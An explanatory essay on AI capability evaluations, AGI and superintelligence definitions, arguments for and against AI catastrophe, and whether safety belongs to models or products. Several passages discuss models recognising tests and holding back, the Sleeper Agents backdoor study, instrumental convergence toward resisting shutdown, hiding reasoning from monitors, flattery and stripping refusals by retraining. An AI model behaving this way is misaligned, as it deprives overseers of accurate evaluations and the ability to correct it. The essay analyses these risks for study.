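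The two new flaws and the expert trials are stronger evidence than the perfect score, because Astra is very unlikely to have memorised attacks on flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI's summary of its finding matches the first of the two conditions, but the expert trials it described covered only a browser and an operating system, which are not obviously "many" critical systems. Later results make the rating more plausible. In November OpenAI gave the specialised model GPT-6 Cyber the same rating. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classified as highly severe.

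Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could help someone make known weapons, and a model at CB-2 could help with new ones. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released with the model in July, Anthropic placed the model at CB-1 but not CB-2. It had reached the same result for Mythos 5 a month earlier, with much less confidence. Anthropic believed that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning make them considerably more capable, but still judged it to be below CB-2.

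Whether a model crosses such a threshold depends partly on the wording, so saying that a model is below it means little without the version of the policy. The CB-2 threshold used to describe help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Under a later version, a model crosses the threshold only if it could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording sounds more demanding, and it's less clear that Mythos 5 would have stayed below the old threshold. OpenAI is also revising its framework, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

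### Why a test result is a lower bound

A model that breaks into a browser during a test has shown that it can, but a model that fails doesn't necessarily lack the ability, because the testers may have used a poor prompt, too few tools or too little computing time. A test result is therefore a lower bound on what the model could do under better conditions.

OpenAI offers its biology model GPT-Rosalind-6 only to approved organisations. The model has the same weights as Astra but refuses less, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). OpenAI tested both for risky biological knowledge.

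| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Questions refused** | 29.2% | 9.4% |
| **Score, with refusals counted as wrong** | 63.3% | 78.3% |

Someone who saw only Astra's score would underestimate what the weights contain by at least 15 percentage points. OpenAI also calculated a score of 85.0 per cent for GPT-Rosalind-6 by counting every refusal as a correct answer. That is above the 80 per cent the company treats as a sign of "High" capability, the level below Critical, whereas both scores in the table are below 80 per cent. The adjusted score is a cautious estimate and may be too high, since the model might have got some of the refused questions wrong.

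A model can also behave differently because it recognises the test. Help Net Security reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being evaluated, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as limitations that the company's models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Better prompts would not necessarily fix this, because a model that holds back in tests might do so whatever the prompt.

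Contamination has the opposite effect, because a model that has memorised the answers gets a score that overstates its ability on new problems. Unequal access to tools can also make a comparison unfair. OpenAI lowered Astra's result on one biology test from 61.6 to 59.2 per cent after finding that Astra could search the web and the models it was compared with could not. So a score is a lower bound on what a model can do on that test, but it may not be a lower bound on what the model can do in the world.

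### The novice trial

A language model's ability to answer biology questions does not necessarily mean it can help a beginner grow cells. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help beginners with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a laboratory, without an instructor or written protocol, on tasks that represent the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers, and the staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used the models.

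The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with language models (5.2 per cent) and five without them (6.6 per cent) completed all three. The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

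The researchers had expected far more people to succeed, about 19 per cent without the models and 40 per cent with them. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so its failure to find a difference is weak evidence that there was none. Other results favour the models somewhat. In the cell task, 68.8 per cent of model users succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and model users were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

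Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. This makes sense for skills such as keeping cells sterile, which are easier to learn by watching someone. The models also often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, which a novice would struggle to notice. Participants who used the models more did no better at the cell task.

The trial is the best public evidence of its kind, but it tested models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, and it clearly cannot be applied to models released a year later. The trial also covers only novices, whereas an expert can recognise a wrong sequence and ask a better question. In September 2026, Anthropic blocked scientists because their use of Claude could support biological weapons development, according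 to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*.

A bioengineering researcher takes a middle position in War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, arguing that AI tools already help moderately skilled people modify existing viruses but cannot invent a new virus from nothing, and that nobody can make one without materials that are hard to obtain. The trial can't settle this, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and all the materials.

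### Training compute as a proxy

A good capability evaluation takes weeks of expert work and needs a finished model. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is much easier to determine, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. Roughly two of the six operations go into the prediction and four into working out how to adjust the weights. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about

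6 × 175,000,000,000 × 300,000,000,000 ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 operations

Models trained with more compute have generally been better at predicting text and at many other tasks. Uuk and colleagues mention abilities that may be missing in a model trained with 10^20 operations and present in one trained with 10^24. Compute is therefore a sensible first filter for deciding which models need closer testing, and several laws use it this way.

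Training compute works less well as a measure of danger. Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6 have identical weights and therefore identical training compute, yet their scores on the biology test were 15 points apart. Tools and extra computing time during use can also raise a model's performance without changing its training compute. Distillation can give a small model some of a large one's abilities with a fraction of the compute, and the compute spent on the large model isn't counted in the small one's total.

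Compute is probably most misleading as a measure of risk for specialised models. Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used Evo 1 and Evo 2, models trained on genomes, to design viruses that infect bacteria, not people, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* points out that a relatively lightweight biology model can do this with the right data. A compute limit set for large language models could therefore miss a small model with a dangerous speciality, while still applying to a very large model that is good only at harmless tasks such as translation.

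Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that in November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies compare models by perplexity instead of compute. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, and a lower number is better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Unlike compute, perplexity measures the result of training, so it would reflect gains from a better training method that needs fewer operations. Companies would have to agree on the text and on how to divide it into tokens, because both affect the number. Even then, a model could learn a great deal about one dangerous subject while its perplexity barely changed, because perplexity is an average over all kinds of text. Pachocki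 would combine it with other measurements.

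## What AGI and superintelligence mean and why they are thought dangerous

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence concern a broad range of abilities, whereas capability thresholds such as OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity each concern one dangerous ability. Many people use "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably, partly because they expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence.

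### Good's machine and Bostrom's definition

In 1965, before the term AGI existed, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Most of the later argument about catastrophe is about whether that condition would hold.

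Whether there would be an explosion depends on how strongly each improvement speeds up the next. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on artificial superintelligence (ASI), distinguish exponential from hyperbolic growth. In exponential growth the rate is constant, so a quantity might double every twelve months. In hyperbolic growth the rate itself rises. If the first doubling took twelve months and each later one took half as long as the one before, the total time would be

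12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

and infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. No physical process does this. Genewein and colleagues note that limits of some kind typically flatten such curves into an S shape long before that point, but nobody knows where the limits lie when AI systems do AI research.

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book of that name. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) paraphrases him as saying that a superintelligence greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify because it can only play chess, and a system slightly better than the best lawyer, chemist and programmer wouldn't qualify because its lead would be too small.

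Genewein and colleagues describe a superintelligence as more cognitively capable than large organisations of people. This matters for safety because people usually rely on organisations to supervise experts. A company's security team can check the work of one brilliant programmer, but it is much less clear how the team could check a system that was better at security than the entire company.

The term "AGI" can also refer to very different levels of ability. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* compares AGI to the ten most competent people the reader knows of, combined into one tireless worker who costs less than the minimum wage. Other definitions require only the ability of a well-educated adult, so what one writer calls AGI may be closer to what others call superintelligence than to what they call AGI.

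### Levels of performance and generality

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine earlier definitions and related ideas before proposing its own scheme. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This definition could be used to measure progress, but it may miss abilities with no clear economic value, such as emotional intelligence. Two researchers had argued in 2023 that chatbots were already AGI because they could handle so many subjects. Morris and colleagues replied that a system that can attempt mathematics but often gets it wrong is not yet general in any useful sense.

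One proposal is to define AGI by what a system can do, regardless of whether it thinks or feels. The system must be able to learn new tasks, but it doesn't need to have a body or be in use. A system that could do an accountant's job would count even if the law barred it from doing so.

Their scheme is a grid with performance on one side and generality on the other. A system is either narrow, meaning that it handles a clearly limited set of tasks, or general. At Level 1, "Emerging", it does about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. Level 2, "Competent", requires it to reach at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, and Level 3, "Expert", at least the 90th. A violin-playing system, for example, would be compared with violinists, not with adults in general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) sets the threshold at the 99th percentile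 for Level 4 and better than every human for Level 5. It places AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, at Level 4 among narrow systems.

A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, which made it "Emerging AGI". "Competent AGI", which no public system had reached, corresponds best to what many earlier writers meant by AGI. A general system at Level 5 would be a superintelligence under this scheme. This doesn't exactly match Bostrom's definition, which requires a system to greatly exceed humans, because a system could reach Level 5 by outperforming every human only slightly.

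The two columns in Morris's grid are a weak point. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an objection by the researchers Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who say that generality comes in degrees and propose five levels of it. A system that could do all office work but no laboratory work would be hard to place in the grid. The overall level, a single rating for "most tasks", can also hide what matters most for safety. Morris and colleagues warn that a system might become strong at chemical engineering before it became strong at ethical reasoning.

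### A score for AGI

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To quantify this, they score AI systems on tests adapted from those psychologists give to people. The tests follow Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed over a century by studying which test results tend to go together. Ten broad abilities each contribute up to 10 percentage points, and a score of 100 per cent means AGI.

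| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

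In August 2026 the definition's website still listed scores for only these two models. The 57 per cent score is for a 2025 model, so it is weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra.

The zeros for storing memories come from tasks such as recalling a grocery list from an earlier day. Developers work around this weakness by feeding old material back into the conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and don't accept them as a substitute for learning. They have a point, since rereading notes is a poor way to learn a trade. But ChatGPT, with its stored notes, may do better on these tasks than the bare model.

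The total also depends on how one combines the ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging them because strengths in some abilities can hide gaps in others. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a total of zero because one of its scores is zero. That seems too harsh for a model that many people find useful, but it shows that a score of 57 per cent doesn't mean GPT-5 is 57 per cent of the way to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system could score 90 per cent and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores.

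An AGI score also doesn't measure how dangerous a system is. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the definition excludes autonomous agency and leaves open whether a system has to do the tasks unprompted. A system could therefore score 100 per cent and only ever answer questions. Conversely, Hendrycks and colleagues think an AI able to engineer a pandemic might arrive before AGI.

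Hendrycks had made a similar point earlier in 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*, written with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They call the term AGI "not very useful" and note that a system might threaten national security and still not count as AGI because it can't fold clothes. They advise governments to watch three abilities instead: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert virology and fully autonomous AI research.

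### Can AGI serve as a goal?

OpenAI's executives have disagreed about the value of the term AGI. When the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he believed the model met the bar for AGI. Days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra scored almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, but the organisation that runs it said this did not prove the model was AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

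Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the term is too contested to guide a whole field. People who use it seem to agree on a goal when they don't. One of the paper's examples is OpenAI, which has used two definitions that a company could meet independently. Its charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most valuable work, while a reported agreement with Microsoft treats AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits.

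Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argue that a vague goal leads to bad science, because nobody can say which result would count as failure. Every definition of AGI involves choosing which abilities are worth having, and researchers can put off that choice by using the word "general". They recommend many specific goals, chosen with people from other disciplines and from the communities the technology affects.

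Morris and colleagues tried to improve the definition of AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues agree that a better definition may help with some of the problems, but they object that a single grand goal crowds out other goals and that the term carries too much hype for a careful definition to remove.

The objection is strong against AGI as a research target, and against any promise a company makes for when it "reaches AGI". It is weaker against the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think there are similar disagreements about "superintelligence", but someone can worry about a system far more capable than any organisation without knowing exactly where AGI begins.

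### The argument for catastrophe

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has worked on the subject for two decades, gives a version of the argument in its 2025 essay *The Problem*. The argument has several premises, and a doubt about one often turns out to be a doubt about another.

The argument that superintelligence is dangerous starts from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. For example, making Stockfish, the leading chess program, stronger has never made it play worse to give an opponent a fair chance.

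Some philosophers reply that a sufficiently intelligent being would recognise moral truths and follow them. But recognising a moral rule doesn't seem to guarantee following it, as clever criminals show. A more practical objection is that the thesis covers all possible minds, whereas developers build a particular kind. They train language models on human writing, and the models may pick up human values along with human knowledge. MIRI answers that a system can pass an ethics test without having the values it describes. That is true, but it doesn't show that the values are missing. The thesis establishes that a capable system with bad goals is possible, and the likelihood of building one depends on training.

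The next premise, known as instrumental convergence, is that the same few intermediate steps help achieve most goals. For example, an agent whose only goal is to prove a mathematical conjecture would benefit from more computers. Being switched off or given a different goal would end its work. The agent would have a reason to stay switched on even without a survival instinct or a dislike of people, because staying on makes a proof more likely.

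This reasoning applies to systems that pursue some outcome over a long time. A chatbot that answers a question and stops has nothing to gain from more computers. A developer could also limit an agent by giving it a small task with a deadline and a budget. The claim about "most goals" is also hard to assess, because nobody knows how to count goals and training doesn't pick them at random.

MIRI replies that solving long problems and pursuing goals are essentially the same thing. Plans fail in a complicated world, so a system that finishes a month-long engineering project must keep finding ways around obstacles. Companies want such systems because they are useful, and MIRI thinks chatbots look aimless mainly because they are bad at long tasks. This is plausible as an account of persistence, but a good building contractor also works around obstacles for two years and still stops when the client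 cancels the job. He stops because he cares about more than finishing the building, so it matters whether training can give a system similar restraint.

### Whether training installs the intended goals

MIRI says that developers "grow" AI systems instead of designing them, because nobody writes down a goal during training or can find one by inspecting the weights afterwards. Developers might choose the wrong goal, which is a failure of outer alignment. They might also choose a good goal but train a system that pursues something else, which is a failure of inner alignment. MIRI considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem.

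Its main analogy is evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans only to pass on their genes, but it gave them desires that used to go along with doing so, such as a taste for sugar and fat. That taste once led people to good food. Now that people can manufacture sweets, it leads many of them to eat badly. A superintelligence might likewise pursue something that went along with the intended goal during training but no longer does once the system has options that no training example contained.

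The analogy with evolution has a serious weakness. Evolution has no foresight, while developers choose the training examples, watch the model's behaviour and can retrain it as often as they like. OpenAI accidentally trained GPT-4o to flatter users because winning their approval had correlated with being helpful. This is the kind of mistake MIRI describes, but users noticed the flattery and OpenAI could undo it.

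MIRI concedes that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, but argues that training works on behaviour, so it rewards both a system that has the right goal and one that only acts as if it does. Penalising a model whenever its reasoning looks dangerous may also teach it to hide such reasoning.

MIRI cites *Sleeper Agents*, an Anthropic experiment from January 2024 in which a model with secret instructions hid them during evaluations and reasoned, incompetently, about when to lie. The experiment is good evidence that tests can miss a goal, but weaker evidence that ordinary training produces such goals, because the researchers deliberately gave the model this one.

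### Correction and the first failure

If a system ends up with the wrong goal and is far more able than the people in charge of it, resisting correction would serve its goal and might succeed. It could behave well until it no longer depended on its developers, or act too fast for them to follow. MIRI points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage, because faster switching does not mean equally faster thought, but current systems already write much faster than people do.

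Critics can reply that people would have other AI systems to watch such a system, and would limit what it can access and control its electricity supply. Hospital boards oversee surgeons whose operations no board member could perform. Genewein and colleagues also stress that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent. It might still need months of experiments to develop a drug, for example.

Those who accept the premise answer that these safeguards may fail together. If developers train the monitoring systems in the same way as the system they monitor, both may have similar flaws, just as two medical apps built on the same model may miss the same drug interaction. Hospital boards can also rely on most surgeons wanting their patients to live, while it is in doubt whether these AI systems would have similar goals. This answer seems fair, but it makes the premise depend on how much the safeguards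 have in common, which developers can influence.

The last premise is that people may not be able to recover from the first failure. Engineers usually make things safe by letting them fail and learning from it. MIRI argues that many problems of superintelligence don't arise in weaker systems, so people must solve them on the "first critical try". For example, testing a shutdown method on systems that can't resist doesn't show whether it would work on one that can.

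If ability grows in small steps, though, people may get a series of warnings. A system slightly too weak to escape control might try anyway and be caught, and its developers could study what went wrong. This is probably the most hopeful objection, but it is weaker if more capable systems are also better at hiding, because the warnings could then stop just as the danger grew. It is weaker still if an intelligence explosion leaves only weeks between a weak system and an overwhelming one.

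The argument in this form needs all five premises. As an invented example, suppose someone thinks each is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it. The chance that they all hold is then

0.8^5 ≈ 0.33

A person who found every step convincing could therefore still think this kind of catastrophe probably won't happen. But a one-in-three risk of permanently losing control would be enormous, so moderate doubts about each premise don't justify dismissing the argument. The calculation also applies only if someone builds a superintelligence, and it leaves out other routes to disaster, such as misuse.

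### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of the view of AI behind this argument. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI is a tool, that people can and should stay in control of it, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. Normal technologies in their sense include electricity and the internet, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant.

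Their case rests on separating methods, such as large language models, from the applications companies build with them and from people's adoption of those applications. Methods can improve suddenly, but the other two stages are slow. Electric motors took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures because factory owners first had to rearrange their factories around them. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but this use made up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

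The separation also weakens one of MIRI's examples. MIRI notes that AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of Go and far surpassed every human player in three days, and infers that AI is unlikely to stay at the human level for long. But a computer can play millions of games of Go at no risk to anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such systems with self-driving cars, which also improve by collecting experience but took more than two decades to develop because a mistake on the road can kill someone. They expect similarly slow progress in other fields where errors have serious consequences or where the necessary knowledge isn't written down.

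Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, "incoherent". They argue, in part, that comparisons between AI and unaided people are misleading. Modern people can do vastly more than their distant ancestors with much the same brains because they have better tools, including AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is its ability to change the world around it. A model might be capable of running a country's electricity grid, but it has no power over the grid until somebody connects it. People who argue that AI could cause a catastrophe tend to treat great power as a result of great capability. If power depends on what people grant, people can limit it even when they cannot limit a system's capability or be sure of its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations,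 and more and more of people's work to consist of controlling AI.

This is a strong reply to the claim that nobody could correct a superintelligence, but capability and power aren't completely separate. Some capabilities, such as GPT-6 Astra's ability to break out of a browser's sandbox, can be used to acquire power. A system that good at breaking into computers could gain some kinds of access that nobody had granted it, though it would still be far from running a grid.

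Slow adoption also gives less protection against a system that a developer uses internally. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks come mainly from deployment, not development, but a company can give a new model access to its own computers long before any hospital or bank buys it.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with MIRI partly about which outcomes should guide policy. They describe what they regard as the median outcome and give no probabilities. Someone could accept their median and still see a 5 per cent chance of disaster, and if the disaster were extinction, that chance might justify drastic measures. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in effect that such measures would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They would rather governments reduced uncertainty and made society more resilient, because this helps in either case.

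### Evidence about a system that does not exist

Nobody can test a superintelligence or count its accidents. Arguments like the one above are useful for showing which assumptions lead to which conclusions, but they cannot show that the assumptions hold for a real machine. Formal theory has the same limit. Genewein and colleagues regard an idealised endpoint of machine intelligence, which they call Universal AI, as theoretically well understood, but theorems about an ideal agent may not carry over to a machine with limited memory that a company has trained under time pressure.

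People choose which real events to use as analogies. MIRI chose evolution and Go, while Narayanan and Kapoor chose electricity and self-driving cars. An analogy deserves weight only if the same mechanism operates in both cases. Go programs improved through practice that was easy to repeat and had a clear score. AI systems can practise writing code in much the same way, so they are more likely to progress rapidly beyond human ability in coding than in running a government.

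Experiments on present models are the only kind of evidence that involves actual AI. They are more informative when a model resists a change to its goals than when it accepts one. Resistance shows that such behaviour is possible, at least under those conditions, whereas a model may accept the change because it has the right values or because it isn't yet able enough to do anything else.

MIRI warns that the first systems to attempt deception will be bad at it and that observers may wrongly conclude there is no threat. That may well be right, but the argument is hard to refute if bad behaviour counts as confirmation and good behaviour as concealment. Experiments would be more informative if both sides said in advance which results would change their minds.

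Forecasts extrapolate trends or collect expert opinion. Genewein and colleagues estimate how fast effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, is growing. Computing power per dollar rises by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to 10 a year. If the trend lasted another decade, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10^10, or ten billion. This estimate is uncertain, though each factor in it is based on past data. The effect on ability is far less clear. The forecast is consistent with ten equal gains in ability over the decade, if each gain takes ten times as much effective compute. It is also consistent with a ten-billion-fold increase, if ability grows in proportion to compute, though it is unclear what that would mean in practice.

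Forecasting questions must be precise enough for someone to check the answer later, but this precision can remove what made them interesting. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor mention a question about "human-machine intelligence parity" on the forecasting site Metaculus, which defines parity by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. A machine could pass those exams and still be unable to do most jobs.

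Expert estimates of extinction risk have a different problem, because there are no past cases to check them against. MIRI's research leadership puts the probability above 90 per cent if governments don't intervene aggressively. It also quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said that if he were advising governments he would give a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, and on another occasion that he actually thought the risk was above 50 per cent. The second figure had no time limit, so the two don't strictly contradict each other. Still, an estimate that depends so much on the wording and the audience is a judgement, and it deserves only as much trust as the reasons behind it.

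## Whether safety belongs to the model or to the product built on it

Foundation models and the products built on them exist, unlike superintelligence, so people can test the boundary between them on real cases. The boundary matters because a company that trains a model and a company that builds an app on it can each regard safety as the other's job.

### Context the model lacks

In March 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology, that it is a mistake to look for safety mainly in the model. Their essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, uses the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. Narayanan and Kapoor ran small tests in which language models wrote persuasive phishing emails tailored to particular people. But the text of such an email can be ordinary, such as a note that mentions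 an urgent deadline and asks a colleague to look at the attached schedule. The harmful part is the attachment, and the model has no access to it. A model that refused every request that might help with phishing would therefore have to refuse to write emails.

Other kinds of misuse follow the same pattern. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly need help with ordinary laboratory biology, such as keeping cells alive. A propagandist could have a model summarise news stories accurately and then add the misleading context himself. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

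Better training might stop a jailbreak, because a jailbreak gets around a refusal that the developer intended, but the phishing request doesn't get around any refusal. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse at the places where attackers use a model's output, which for phishing means email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They would still have red teams attack models, but to give early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do. They also want outsiders to lead this work, since a developer has little reason to build the strongest attack with its own model if it can't fix what it finds.

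To assess the risk of fraud, then, someone has to find out whether a scanner catches the email and whether the victim's bank delays a suspicious payment. Testing the model shows only how much more persuasive or cheaper to produce the emails have become. The company that runs the chatbot can't see the attachment either, but it may notice an account that has requested the same email for four hundred people. Narayanan and Kapoor think finding such accounts afterwards is far easier than building safety into the model, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests together.

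Their argument partly applies to the product as well. A filter on the product's output has only the same innocent text to work with, so it lacks the same context. Knowing who the user is or what happens to the text afterwards would help, but some of that knowledge lies outside the product too.

### When the model is the right place to intervene

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model can refuse to make them without further context. They originally also listed sexual images of adults made without consent, but a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person consented. They withdrew the example but added that many developers reasonably refuse to make any nude images.

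This correction seems to weaken their general claim, because it makes the question one of costs. Suppose that a share p of some type of request serves a harmful purpose, that refusing one of these prevents a harm H, and that refusing a harmless request loses a benefit B. Refusing all such requests is then worthwhile if

p × H > (1 − p) × B

In one invented example, one email request in 10,000 is for phishing and does 500 times as much harm as an ordinary email does good. The left side is then 0.05 B and the right side is about 1 B, so the model should write the emails. In another, only one advanced virology request in ten million comes from someone making a weapon, but the harm is a billion times the usual benefit. The left side is then 100 B and the right side is still about 1 B. The model knows equally little about the user's purpose in both cases, but a blanket refusal makes sense only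 for the virology requests. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that H is much smaller than this, because the information is on the internet and the hard steps are in the laboratory. That is a fair reply, but it is a claim about how much the model helps, and testers have to check it on the model itself.

Cullen O'Keefe's *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) responds to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. O'Keefe agrees with several of its points but argues that some safety measures make most sense at the model and others at the system or its surroundings, so a blanket rule either way is unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already qualified their claim "with a few exceptions", so the disagreement is largely about how many exceptions there are and how much they matter.

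One reason to think model-level safety measures matter is that they can protect every product that runs on the model. If a developer keeps dangerous material out of the training data, a jailbreak can't extract what the model never learned. *Position* (2026) sorts ways of limiting what models can do into three layers: the training data, the weights, and the system around them. Each layer has typical weaknesses when developers rely on it alone. For instance, much dangerous knowledge is also useful, and a model may be able to piece together something harmful from harmless parts. The paper therefore recommends using all three layers.

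Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can leave out the system prompt and the filters. Only safety measures trained into the weights come with the download, and even these may not last, since a short retraining with little computing power can remove a model's refusals. An assessor must therefore examine the weights themselves, including what they can do after retraining.

The weights alone still don't show how much harm a release would add. Narayanan, Kapoor and others judged this marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws and substantial for intimate images made without consent. The finding about software flaws is from 2024 and may well not hold for a model that can find unknown flaws in a browser.

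### A proposed line between model and system

Whether a safety measure belongs to the model depends on where the model ends. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (March 2026) found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms in academic papers and official documents, but only 43 of "AI model". Developers also use the terms inconsistently. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and has published "system cards" since GPT-4, while Google's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers the product's safety filters.

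The paper proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and their architecture, which specifies exactly how to compute an output from them. A component of the system belongs to the model if it is made of trained parameters.

| Part | Made of trained parameters? | Belongs to the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Adapter (a small set of extra weights attached to a finished model) | Yes | Yes |
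| System prompt | No | No |
| Database that the system searches for answers | No | No |
| Temperature (a setting for how random the output is) | No | No |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Sometimes | Sometimes |

The proposed definition works well when different companies control the model and the product. In September 2025 a court in Shanghai convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chat app, of producing obscene material for profit. AlienChat ran on another company's language model, and the developers argued that the model could already write sexual text. The court looked instead at how they had changed the system prompts and configured the safety constraints. Under the definition, they had changed the system and not the model, which fits the verdict. But this doesn't show that the model was safe. If a few instructions were enough to produce this behaviour, other apps on the same model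 could have the same problem.

The distinction between model and system also shows when a remedy may not fix the problem. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority temporarily restricted ChatGPT, partly because of the personal data OpenAI had used for training. The order applied to the service, but whatever the model had learned from that data was in its weights. Under the proposal, training data belongs to the model, and data looked up while the system is running belongs to the system. Changing the app could fix a problem with looked-up data, but could not remove what the model had learned in training.

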